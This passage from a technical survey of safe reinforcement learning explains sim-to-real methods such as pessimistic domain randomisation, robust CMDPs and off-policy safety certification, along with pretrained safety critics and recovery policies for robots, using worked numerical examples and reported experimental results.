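SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It keeps the randomised simulators but charges the agent for entering situations where they disagree. It works as follows:

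1. Draw a set of simulators with random parameters. For each one, draw n more simulators to serve as its ensemble.
2. In each main simulator, let the policy choose an action.
3. Give the same state and action to all n simulators in the ensemble and record the next state that each one predicts.
4. Calculate the variance of each component of the predicted state, such as position or speed, and add these variances together. Call the sum v(s, a).
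5. Record a cost of c(s, a) + λv(s, a) instead of c(s, a), where λ sets the degree of pessimism.
6. Continue from the next state in the main simulator.
7. Train the policy on these runs with any constrained algorithm, keeping the average penalised cost within the original budget.

Suppose three simulators predict that the car will be at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres. The variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.0067. With λ = 45, a value that worked on the real race car, the penalty adds 0.3 to the step's cost even if the car is nowhere near an obstacle. In SPiDR, λ stays fixed during training and is separate from the Lagrange multiplier that a Lagrangian algorithm may adjust on the penalised cost.

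As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a sufficiently large penalty meets the budget on the real system. In the theorem, the penalty is γL/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between any simulator's next state and the real one. Neither L nor that distance is known, so the algorithm replaces the expression with λv and leaves λ to be tuned. The proof therefore applies to a given λ only if λv is at least as large as the expression it replaces.

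To tune λ, they first measure the typical size of v in simulation and choose a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start on the real system with the largest λ in the range and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first λ is large enough, the first deployment is safe and later trials only improve the reward. But choosing the first λ requires judging how accurate the simulator is, and each later trial deliberately moves the robot closer to its limit.

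### When all the simulators omit the same thing

SPiDR assumes that the simulators disagree most where they are most wrong. The supporting theorem bounds the largest error by

$$D_{\max}\le C_1 v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}$$

Here ε limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of reality, and of each simulator, from the mixture of all the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not ε. If something can happen in reality that is impossible in every simulator, reality's divergence from the mixture is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

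The proof also requires the predictions to differ by at least a minimum amount in every state. Under that assumption v is never zero, so a large enough λ can cover all four terms. As and colleagues accept that the variance understates the error if all the predictions coincide, but they consider it mild to assume a minimum difference because real systems are noisy. However, v comes entirely from simulated predictions, so noise in the real system doesn't increase it. If the simulators agree exactly, v is zero and no value of λ helps.

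Penalizing disagreement between simulators can help even with an error they all share, such as the missing brake delay. If the simulators have different friction coefficients but all omit the delay, they will still predict different stopping points for a fast car. The penalty for that disagreement favors slower driving, which also reduces the distance the car travels during the delay. This works because the errors from friction and from the missing delay both grow with speed.

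| Error | Do the simulators disagree? | Can the penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown friction, randomised | Yes, when the car brakes or turns hard | Yes |
| Delay missing from every simulator | Only about other effects of speed | Yes, if these make the car slow down |
| Person missing from every simulator | No | Not unless it makes the car more careful for another reason |
| Type of harm missing from the cost | Not about the harm | Only by accident |

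An experiment on a simulated race-car task supports the second case. Every training simulator used a simple car model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. Of the four methods tested, only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues also checked the penalty directly. In each task, the average penalty was at least roughly as large as the difference between the training and test costs, though with almost no margin for a walking humanoid. In a separate analysis of a pole balanced on a cart, disagreement was greatest near the upright position, where a small push can make the pole fall either way. None of these tests added a kind of hazard absent from training.

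### Tests on a race car and a four-legged robot

The real race car had to drive to a goal past obstacles in fixed positions. Collisions incurred a cost that increased with speed, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The second robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 on every time step in which any joint was outside the middle 75% of its range, since extreme joint positions can make the legs collide with each other.

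As and colleagues trained each policy only in simulation, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robots. On the Go1, this pattern held with both SAC and PPO as the underlying algorithm.

SPiDR's caution did not reduce the car's reward. The policy trained with domain randomisation often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policy stopped in time. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and reality.

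So few trials provide little information about rare failures, but they are enough to show a large difference in average cost. The hazards also suited simulation, because the car's obstacles never moved, a motion-capture system measured the car's position, and the Go1's joint sensors measured its cost reliably. The experiments therefore test errors in the simulator's dynamics, but not what happens when an unfamiliar object appears.

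The simulated comparison covered the race car, a Safety Gym task and four tasks from a benchmark with altered physics. In most of these tasks, the test environment varied a parameter that training had kept fixed, such as friction or the length of a pole. SPiDR met the budget in all six, while neither domain randomisation nor training in a single simulator did.

An ensemble of one (n = 1) has no disagreement between members, so the penalty is zero. As and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 128 on three walking and running tasks, and the cost stayed within the budget in all three from n = 8 upwards. Training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation for ensembles of up to 32.

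### Robust CMDPs

Another approach replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, describe a *robust CMDP* in which the designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics, known as the uncertainty set:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P} J_r^p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_c^p(\pi)\le d$$

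The policy with a cost of 10 on four floors and 60 on the fifth is not feasible here, because its worst cost is 60. If the real dynamics belong to 𝒫, any feasible policy is safe on the real system. This guarantee doesn't require L or λ, but 𝒫 must be large enough to include the real dynamics. If 𝒫 is too large, there may be no feasible policy.

The worst case is also hard to calculate. Most methods assume that it can be chosen separately for every state and action, which lets the critic work backwards one step at a time. The imaginary floor can then be slippery whenever the car brakes and sticky whenever it steers away, which is worse for the car than any single real floor. The dynamics that are worst for reward may also differ from those that are worst for cost.

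Some methods approximate the worst case with an adversary that disturbs the robot during training. This is fine in a simulator but potentially dangerous on real equipment. Queeney and colleagues instead let the robot act normally. When they later update the cost critic, they replace the recorded next state with a worse one nearby, which the robot never has to experience.

### RAMU

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a less extreme method called RAMU. It gives bad cases extra weight without considering only the worst one, and it needs just one training environment. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, it creates altered next states:

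$$\tilde s' = s+(s'-s)(1+x)$$

In RAMU's experiments, x was a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 for each component of the state, so the altered robot moved up to 20% more or less than the original. RAMU creates five such states, calculates a future cost for each and sorts the costs from highest to lowest. It then takes a weighted average, and with the settings used in the experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five costs are 30, 20, 10, 10 and 5, the ordinary average is 15 but RAMU's estimate is about 21.

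Queeney and Benosman trained agents on five simulated tasks and tested them with altered physics. The adversarial method in the table interfered with 5% of the agent's actions during training. Reward and cost are relative to those of standard constrained training.

| Method | Policies within budget | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
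| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

Domain randomisation helped a lot when it varied the parameter that changed in the tests, but hardly at all when it varied a different one. RAMU did slightly better than domain randomisation on the right parameter, without knowing which parameter would change, but it still exceeded the budget in one in five cases. Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to a robust problem, but the guarantee covers only the range of altered dynamics the designer chose.

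The formula also can't introduce a new kind of event. If an object such as a parked vehicle stays still in the recorded data, s′ − s is zero for its position, so it stays still in RAMU's altered data too.

On the real Go1, As and colleagues found that RAMU followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. The comparison was harsh on RAMU, which used its default settings and a single simulator. They suggest that the lack of domain randomisation caused the falls and that the two techniques could be combined.

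### A guarantee for cascade systems

Dynamics missing from the simulator are easier to account for when they belong to a separate part of the machine. A drone, for example, moves sideways by tilting. In a simplified simulator, the policy can set the tilt directly and instantly. On the full drone, a lower-level controller takes time to bring the actual tilt towards the commanded one.

Engineers call this a *cascade system*, because the tilt affects the drone's position but the position doesn't affect the tilt. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove that a policy trained in the simplified simulator stays safe for a whole episode on the full system with probability at least

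$$1-\delta-\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified simulator.
- e₀ is the initial difference between the actual and commanded tilt.
- α is the share of this tracking error that remains after one step.
- β is the extra error caused by each unit of change in the command.
- D is a limit on the total expected change in the command over the episode.
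- M measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the next position and speed.

The proof adds up the tracking errors over the episode. An error that shrinks by a factor of α at each step contributes at most 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) times its original size.

Suppose δ = 0.025, M = 0.1, e₀ = 0, β = 0.5 and D = 0.4. The guaranteed probability of safety is 1 − 0.025 − 0.04 = 93.5% with a good controller (α = 0.5) and 77.5% with a slow one (α = 0.9). If the policy also changed its commands ten times as much, the formula would give a negative number, so there would be no guarantee. A designer can compensate for poor tracking by making δ smaller, as long as a feasible policy remains.

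The theorem covers only this kind of error. It assumes that the simplified and full models move in the same way whenever the tilt equals the command, which isn't true if there is an unexpected gust of wind or the simplified model has the wrong mass.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal on the edge of its safe region. They ran each version of the controller from 100 starting points. Failures occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. This agrees with the direction of the theorem but doesn't test its numbers. During training, they limited the average discounted cost per step to 0.025, which is looser than limiting the expected number of unsafe steps in the whole episode to 0.025.

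### Checking the policy against real data

All of these guarantees depend on an assumption about the sim-to-real gap. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on this gap that varies with the state and action and holds throughout the state space with a stated probability. A designer could use such a bound to identify where a simulator is trustworthy.

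In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test the policy instead of the simulator. They argue that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy in a particular environment. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe baseline policy is already running on the real system, and uses the baseline's data to estimate a new policy's cost before the new policy acts on that system.

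The estimate relies on *importance weights*. Suppose that in some state the baseline turns left 50% of the time and the new policy would turn left 80% of the time. A left turn has a cost of 10, and a right turn has a cost of 0. Dejavu multiplies the cost of each recorded left turn by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which gives 16. The weighted average is 0.5 × 16 = 8, which equals the new policy's expected cost of 0.8 × 10.

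Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on the weighted cost and deploys the new policy only if the bound is within the budget. It can then use that policy as the next baseline. Dejavu divides the allowed chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy among all future tests, so that chance doesn't grow as the tests continue. A poor simulator makes Dejavu reject more policies or collect more data, but does not weaken the guarantee.

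Over many steps, however, the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore works best when the new policy stays close to the baseline. It also can't assess an action the baseline never takes, such as opening valve 3. Dejavu caps the weights to keep the estimate stable, but the estimated cost can be too low when the cap takes effect.

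Tangri and Calliess compared the methods on three simulated tasks with deliberately optimistic training simulators. Across 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its allowed chance of deploying an unsafe policy. SPiDR also stayed safe, but it earned less reward and needed a separately tuned penalty for each environment. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. Dejavu was allowed up to 10 million steps of real data on the larger tasks, while SPiDR used none. Dejavu's guarantee assumes that the real system doesn't change over time.

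### What caution costs

A penalty for uncertainty uses up part of the safety budget. In the earlier example, disagreement between three simulators added 0.3 to the cost of a step. If this happened on every step, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 would be 0.3 × 100 = 30. With a budget of 25, no policy would be feasible, even one that never touched an obstacle. A wider range of random parameters generally increases disagreement, so a designer who tries to cover every possibility can leave no feasible policy.

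A simpler form of caution is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this for the real race car, using budgets of 7.5 and 0 in simulation. The cost on the real car fell but remained too high. With a budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the budget even in simulation. A smaller budget also restricts the car equally everywhere, including on stretches where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR's penalty leaves the agent free to use those stretches.

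Too much pessimism can reduce reward without making the system safer. In a task where a cart balances a pole, one value of λ kept the cost within the budget for every range of motor strength that As and colleagues tried, but reduced the reward somewhat. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises existing methods for either sacrificing efficiency or failing under unmodelled dynamics, and proposes a policy whose level of caution can change during deployment. Zubia and colleagues add noise to the actions during pretraining, mainly to produce a better guide for later learning.

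SPiDR's safety theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the penalised budget. If no policy does, As and colleagues see improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system as the only options.

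## Safety critics and recovery policies trained in advance

An agent can learn in simulation which actions are dangerous, separately from any policy, and use that knowledge as it continues learning on the real system. Suppose a delivery robot practises in a simulated office. It learns a route to the kitchen and that turning too fast near a doorway ends in a collision. The route is useless in another building, but fast turns near doorways are still dangerous there. A *safety critic* is trained only to recognise danger. It takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the chance of failure, and a simple rule then blocks any action for which that chance is too high.

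### How the critic scores an action

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train the critic with this update:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure, such as a fallen robot, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 at a failure and is multiplied by γ_safe for each step back from it. The factor 1 − I(s) is included because a failure ends the episode. The designer only has to recognise a failure once it has happened, and the critic learns which earlier actions lead to it.

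The blocking rule sets the probability of any action that scores above a threshold ε to zero and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings are γ_safe = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. An action that is certain to cause a failure five steps later scores 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so the rule blocks it. If the failure is seven steps away, the action scores about 0.08 and the rule allows it.

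| Steps until the failure | Score if the failure is certain | Chance of failure above which the rule blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 85% |
| 7 | 0.08 | Never blocked |

The score mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen, and with these settings it gives at most six steps of warning. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent acts. A car moving at 2 m/s with ten decisions a second covers 1.2 metres in six steps, which leaves plenty of room to brake. At 100 decisions a second it covers 12 cm, less than the 25 cm the car in the earlier example needed to stop.

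Small risks can also add up without triggering the rule. If every step carries a 4.7% chance of failure, the score stays at about 0.099, just under the threshold, but the chance of at least one failure over 30 steps is 76%.

### SQRL: pretraining on one task and learning another

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". Pretraining takes place where failures do no harm:

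1. The agent practises an easier version of the task with SAC. It favours actions that score just below the threshold, because these provide the most information about where danger begins.
2. At intervals, it runs a few episodes with the blocking rule switched on and stores them in a small separate buffer.
3. It updates the critic from this buffer.

The agent then moves to the new task:

4. The policy proposes several actions, and the rule discards those that score above ε. The agent picks one of the rest, favouring those the policy considers more likely. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest score.
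5. Training updates the policy for the new reward. A Lagrange multiplier penalises high scores, so the policy gradually stops proposing actions that the rule would block.

The separate buffer keeps the agent's nearly random behaviour from the start of training out of the critic's training data. Reckless actions often followed careful ones in that period, so a critic trained on it would overestimate the danger of even careful actions.

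Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route. It fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. It took the longer route with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2.

In the second problem, a four-legged robot, Minitaur, pretrained at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. With the safety critic, it fell about 5% of the time, while with ordinary SAC it fell about three times as often. The SAC agent had also pretrained on the slower task, so the difference shows what the critic adds to a pretrained policy. Learning the faster gait took 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 500 steps, or at least 1,000 episodes, so if the percentage refers to episodes, the robot still fell at least about 50 times with the critic.

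In the third problem, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube, and the new task required a larger rotation. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed the task better.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy SQRL uses on the new task keeps its discounted chance of failure within ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent will later encounter, and that a safe action always exists. It also assumes that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above ε. Srinivasan and colleagues say they don't make these assumptions in their experiments. Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the discounted chance of failure, which was below 0.1 in the example where the agent failed in 76% of episodes.

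### Recovery RL: a second policy for getting out of danger

SQRL trains one policy both to earn reward and to avoid danger. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) argues that these aims conflict and gives each its own policy. The *task policy* is trained only to maximise reward, and the *recovery policy* to minimise the critic's score. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and if the critic's score for that action is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

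This makes the task policy harder to train. Suppose it proposes driving forward and the recovery policy turns the robot left instead. If the training data records "left" as the action, the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes "forward", and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore records the proposed action with the actual result, so the task policy learns that proposing "forward" here turns the robot left, as if the environment worked that way. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling in a block-lifting task, the agent rarely succeeded.

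The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided a gripper towards the block and added noise near it to make accidents more likely.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
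| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 |

The first six tasks were simulated. The last used a real da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only pictures from an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, compared with two to 20 times as many in simulation.

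This ratio leaves out the violations in the recordings. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores (99 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 10, and adding the 649 recorded violations would reduce the score to about 0.15. The omission favors Recovery RL over the unconstrained agent, which used no such data, but doesn't affect the comparison with constrained methods, which received the same pretrained critic. However, a supervised nudge into a plastic obstacle is probably much less harmful than an uncontrolled collision, and one set of recordings can be used for several tasks.

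The method may also need fewer examples than the table suggests. In the block task, performance stayed good with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained only about 18. Results were far worse without pretraining. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance much less, so most of the benefit came from pretraining.

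### Variants of the blocking rule

In 2020, Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed *Conservative Safety Critics*, which keeps the threshold but trains the critic to overestimate the chance of failure. The critic's errors then tend to block harmless actions instead of allowing dangerous ones. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* compared this method with CVPO, another off-policy algorithm, on two Safety Gym tasks. The conservative critic kept safety costs lower than CVPO did, but its agent performed the tasks less well.

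The *safety layer* of Gal Dalal and colleagues (2018) doesn't discard a dangerous action. It changes the action as little as possible. The layer learns a linear model of how an action a changes a safety signal c, such as closeness to a wall: the next value is about c(s) + g(s)ᵀa. If only one limit C is at stake, the corrected action is

$$a^*=a-\max\left(0,\;\frac{c(s)+g(s)^{T}a-C}{g(s)^{T}g(s)}\right)g(s)$$

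Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, and each unit of throttle adds 0.5. A throttle of 1 would raise the signal to 1.3. The layer reduces the throttle by (0.3/0.25) × 0.5 = 0.6, leaving 0.4, which brings the signal to exactly 1.

This calculation needs no search, but it looks only one step ahead. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* that the layer assumes changing a single action is enough to keep the system safe, which is false for anything with momentum. With ten decisions a second, the car at 2 m/s travels 20 cm per step and needs 25 cm to stop, so once it is close enough to hit the obstacle in the next step, it can no longer avoid a collision. Barrier functions can account for momentum, but they need a model of the dynamics.

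### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

Hsu and colleagues add a stage between simulation and reality, modelled on test tracks for autonomous cars. Their robot uses a camera to navigate furnished rooms. A *performance policy* steers it toward the target, and a *backup policy* takes over when the robot risks a collision.

#### A critic that learns from near misses

The critics in SQRL and Recovery RL learn from a signal that is 0 until something goes wrong. Hsu and colleagues use a graded signal g(s), such as minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, and this update:

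$$Q_b(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_b(s',a')\Big\}$$

As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the worst value of g along the robot's future path, assuming it takes the safest available action at every later step. If the robot's distances from obstacles would be 1.0, 0.6, 0.08 and 0.4 metres, the score is −0.08. With a threshold of −0.10, the backup policy takes over, because the robot would pass within 10 cm of an obstacle. The critic learns from the 8 cm pass that the manoeuvre was risky, whereas a critic trained only on collisions would treat it as safe.

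Training starts with γ = 0.8, so that the critic's scores mainly reflect imminent danger, and gradually raises γ towards 1. Hsu and colleagues mapped the critics' scores around obstacles and found that their critic marked a thicker unsafe zone with a gradual edge. The critics trained on binary labels marked thin zones and missed some unsafe areas entirely, which left the robot little room to steer away.

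#### Training in three stages

In simulation, the performance policy and the backup policy learn together in up to 500 rooms with random furniture. At first the backup policy chooses many or all of the actions, so that it becomes competent early. The share of actions it chooses this way then falls to zero, while the probability that it is allowed to override the performance policy rises from zero to one. By the end, the performance policy is learning under the same supervision that it will have later.

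The performance policy also receives a list of random numbers, z, which stays the same for a whole episode. Training rewards the robot for behaving recognisably differently under different values of z, so it produces a distribution of policies. For example, one value might take the robot to the left of a table and another to the right.

In the laboratory stage, the networks stay fixed and the override is always on. Training changes only the distribution of z, so ways of moving that suit the new rooms become more common. In the final stage, the robot uses the resulting distribution in real rooms.

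Hsu and colleagues compared their method with agents using critics similar to those in SQRL and Recovery RL. Their method had between 4% and 77% fewer violations during laboratory training, depending on the setting, and 23% fewer in the most realistic one. Their versions of the other critics assumed the safest next action, whereas the originals averaged over the policy's actions, so this isn't an exact test of the published algorithms. In three simpler settings, skipping the simulation stage increased violations in the laboratory by 60%, 11% and 65%.

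#### The guarantee

The laboratory stage also produces a certificate, based on a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. Let P₀ be the distribution of policies after simulation and P the one after N laboratory rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected success rate in new rooms is at least

$$R_{\text{lab}}(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\log\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

R_lab is the average success rate in the laboratory rooms. The square root term is subtracted because the policies may suit only those rooms. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P₀, so heavy adaptation weakens the guarantee. The same formula works for safety if R is the fraction of runs without a collision.

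Hsu and colleagues set δ = 0.01. With this value, the deduction is about 19 percentage points for 100 rooms and 7 for 1,000, even without adaptation. They used a slightly tighter version of the formula and 1,000 rooms for the most realistic setting. They then tested the policies on a four-legged robot in ten real rooms at Princeton University, three times in each.

| Runs without a collision | Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | Policy distribution without safety training | SQRL |
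|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 70.8% | 30.4% | No guarantee |
| New simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Real rooms, 30 trials | 86.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

The robot collided in 4 of its 30 real trials, compared with 10 for SQRL. It reached the target in 23. The three unfinished trials all took place in one cluttered room, where the backup policy kept turning the robot away. With a threshold of −0.05 instead of −0.10, the robot reached the target in that room.

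The guarantee assumes that the laboratory rooms and the real rooms are independent draws from the same distribution. In this experiment, the "laboratory" was a simulator with realistic furniture and layouts, because few university groups could set up hundreds of physical rooms. The proof therefore covers only new simulated rooms, and the evidence for real rooms is limited to the 30 trials. If those trials were independent, four collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 28%, and repeated trials in the same room provide less information than independent ones.

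The certificate also applies only to the finished policies, so it doesn't limit collisions during the laboratory stage, when the agent is still learning. A guarantee of 70.8% allows a collision in 29% of runs, which would be unacceptable in a house with small children.

### Safety representations and later work

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (ICLR 2025) gives the policy a prediction of danger as an extra input instead of using the prediction to block actions. Its *steps-to-cost* model estimates how many steps separate the current state from an unsafe one. The output is a probability for each range of distances, for example 60% for one to five steps, 30% for six to ten and 10% for more than ten.

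After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state. If the agent never reached one, the label is the model's maximum distance. The model learns to predict these labels from the behaviour of many past policies.

The paper motivates this with the example of a small island that an agent must cross without stepping into water. An ordinary agent learned to give every square a low value after its early failures, and then moved back and forth between two or three squares. When the researchers also gave the agent the distance to the nearest water as input, it learned the route.

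With no pretraining, adding the learned model to CPO had these effects:

| Task | Violations or cost during training | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 6,667 → 4,797 drops | Return 4,154 → 7,176 |
| Driving in traffic | Total cost 2,715 → 1,997 | Success rate 9% → 47% |
| Safety Gym, reaching goals | Cost rate 0.0161 → 0.0149 | Return 6.3 → 11.6 |
| Safety Gym, pressing buttons | Cost rate 0.0164 → 0.0153 | Return 0.9 → 2.2 |

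The agents performed much better, but the gains in safety were smaller. The hand still dropped the pen thousands of times. Over Safety Gym's usual 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.0149 is an average cost of about 15, above the limit of 10.

The model can also transfer between tasks. The researchers trained it on the button task and used it for the goal task. Without further training, it helped CPO learn faster and meet the limit sooner. A model trained from scratch on the goal task still did better in the end, because the two tasks have different hazards. When the researchers kept training the transferred model, it matched the final performance of the model trained from scratch and met the limit sooner.

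Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, also train a classifier to predict danger while the agent learns. They point out that nobody can label an action as definitely safe, since it might still lead to a failure later. The classifier therefore compares actions from runs that ended in failure with actions from all runs. If its output is F, the estimated risk is F/(1 − F), so an output of 0.2 means a risk of 25%. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the risk, and the episode ends early if the risk exceeds a threshold. On four simulated robots, this method clearly outperformed other model-free ones. However, the classifier can't start learning to predict risk until the agent has failed.

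If an exact model is available, the risk can be calculated instead of learned. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that translates a grid world into a formal model and, before training starts, calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching lava. A shield then blocks actions above a chosen risk. Because this probability isn't discounted, a distant danger counts as much as a near one. In a second world, where an adversary chases the agent, the software calculates the risk against the worst possible adversary, so the agent doesn't have to learn evasion by being caught. Both worlds are small and fully known, whereas the learned critics had to work from camera images.

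### How pretrained critics fail

#### Dangers missing from the data

Like a simulator, recorded data can leave out a danger such as a glass door, and the critic may then score driving into one as safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control when violations happened:

| Task | Share of violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95–98% |
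| Maze | 83–86% |
| Maze, from images | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block, with a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% |

The ranges cover two kinds of recovery policy. On the surgical robot, the task policy was in control at every violation, so the critic had scored each action that caused one as acceptable. A better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them. The moving obstacle also caused many misses, which makes sense because its position adds many more situations for the recordings to cover.

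#### Recovery that starts too late

In the maze and the simpler block task, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. These failures include cases where the critic detected the danger too late for any policy to help. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold separately for each task, and with their settings recovery starts only two to eight steps before a violation, even when the violation is certain. Where a good recovery policy is hard to learn, they suggest having the critic alert a human supervisor instead.

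A higher discount gives more warning. With a threshold of 0.1, raising γ_safe from 0.7 to 0.9 extends the maximum warning from six steps to 21. But in Thananjeyan and colleagues' navigation tasks, a discount that was too high spread high risk scores over so much of the map that safe and unsafe positions became hard to tell apart. Like a critic with a low discount, the steps-to-cost model can miss distant danger. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* gives the example of a long single track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track is already in serious danger, but the model rates its position as safe because the end is so many steps away.

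Intervening early doesn't help if the backup policy can't handle the situation. In one of Hsu and colleagues' simulated rooms, a cautious threshold of −0.15 made the backup policy steer the robot away from the target and towards a wall, where it got stuck. Across the realistic rooms, the success rate was 68% with a threshold of −0.05, 79% with −0.10 and 76% with −0.15.

#### A critic for a policy that has changed

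The scores in SQRL and Recovery RL depend on what the agent does after the action. Suppose an action takes a robot onto a narrow ledge. If a clumsy policy then falls off 40% of the time on the next step, the correct score is 0.7² × 0.4 ≈ 0.20, and the rule blocks the action. If a skilled policy falls only 2% of the time, the score is 0.01. A critic that learned from the clumsy policy therefore keeps a skilled robot off the ledge needlessly. A critic that learned from a skilled policy may still allow the action after the robot has begun to run faster and falls 40% of the time.

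Updating the critic during the new task reduces this mismatch. In SQRL's Minitaur experiment, updating it significantly increased the reward, because a frozen critic was too pessimistic. Hsu and colleagues' critic doesn't depend on the performance policy because it assumes the safest action at every later step, but this assumption is realistic only if the backup policy can find those actions. The steps-to-cost model learns from many policies, so its predictions change less when the current policy changes. In a comparison using CPO, a version that learned only from the current policy helped less, and a single number for that policy's chance of failure didn't help.

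If the critic is too pessimistic, updates on harmless experience near the blocked actions can gradually lower those actions' risk scores. Updates can correct an overly optimistic critic with binary labels only after a failure on the real system. A distance-based critic can learn from a near miss instead, provided that the robot can measure how close it came to failure.

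## Learned models of how the environment behaves

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, whereas a safety critic predicts only whether the action is dangerous. An agent can therefore practise inside a dynamics model as it would in a simulator. A neural network can learn the model from recorded transitions, so engineers don't have to write it by hand. This suits systems such as data-centre cooling plants, which are too complex to simulate well but produce operating logs. If the agent sees through a camera, the model usually compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list changes. Researchers call this a *world model*.

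### Practising inside a learned model

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, describe a typical training loop. Their method, SMBPO, works as follows:

1. Run a random policy on the real system to collect some initial data.
2. Train an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward from all the data so far.
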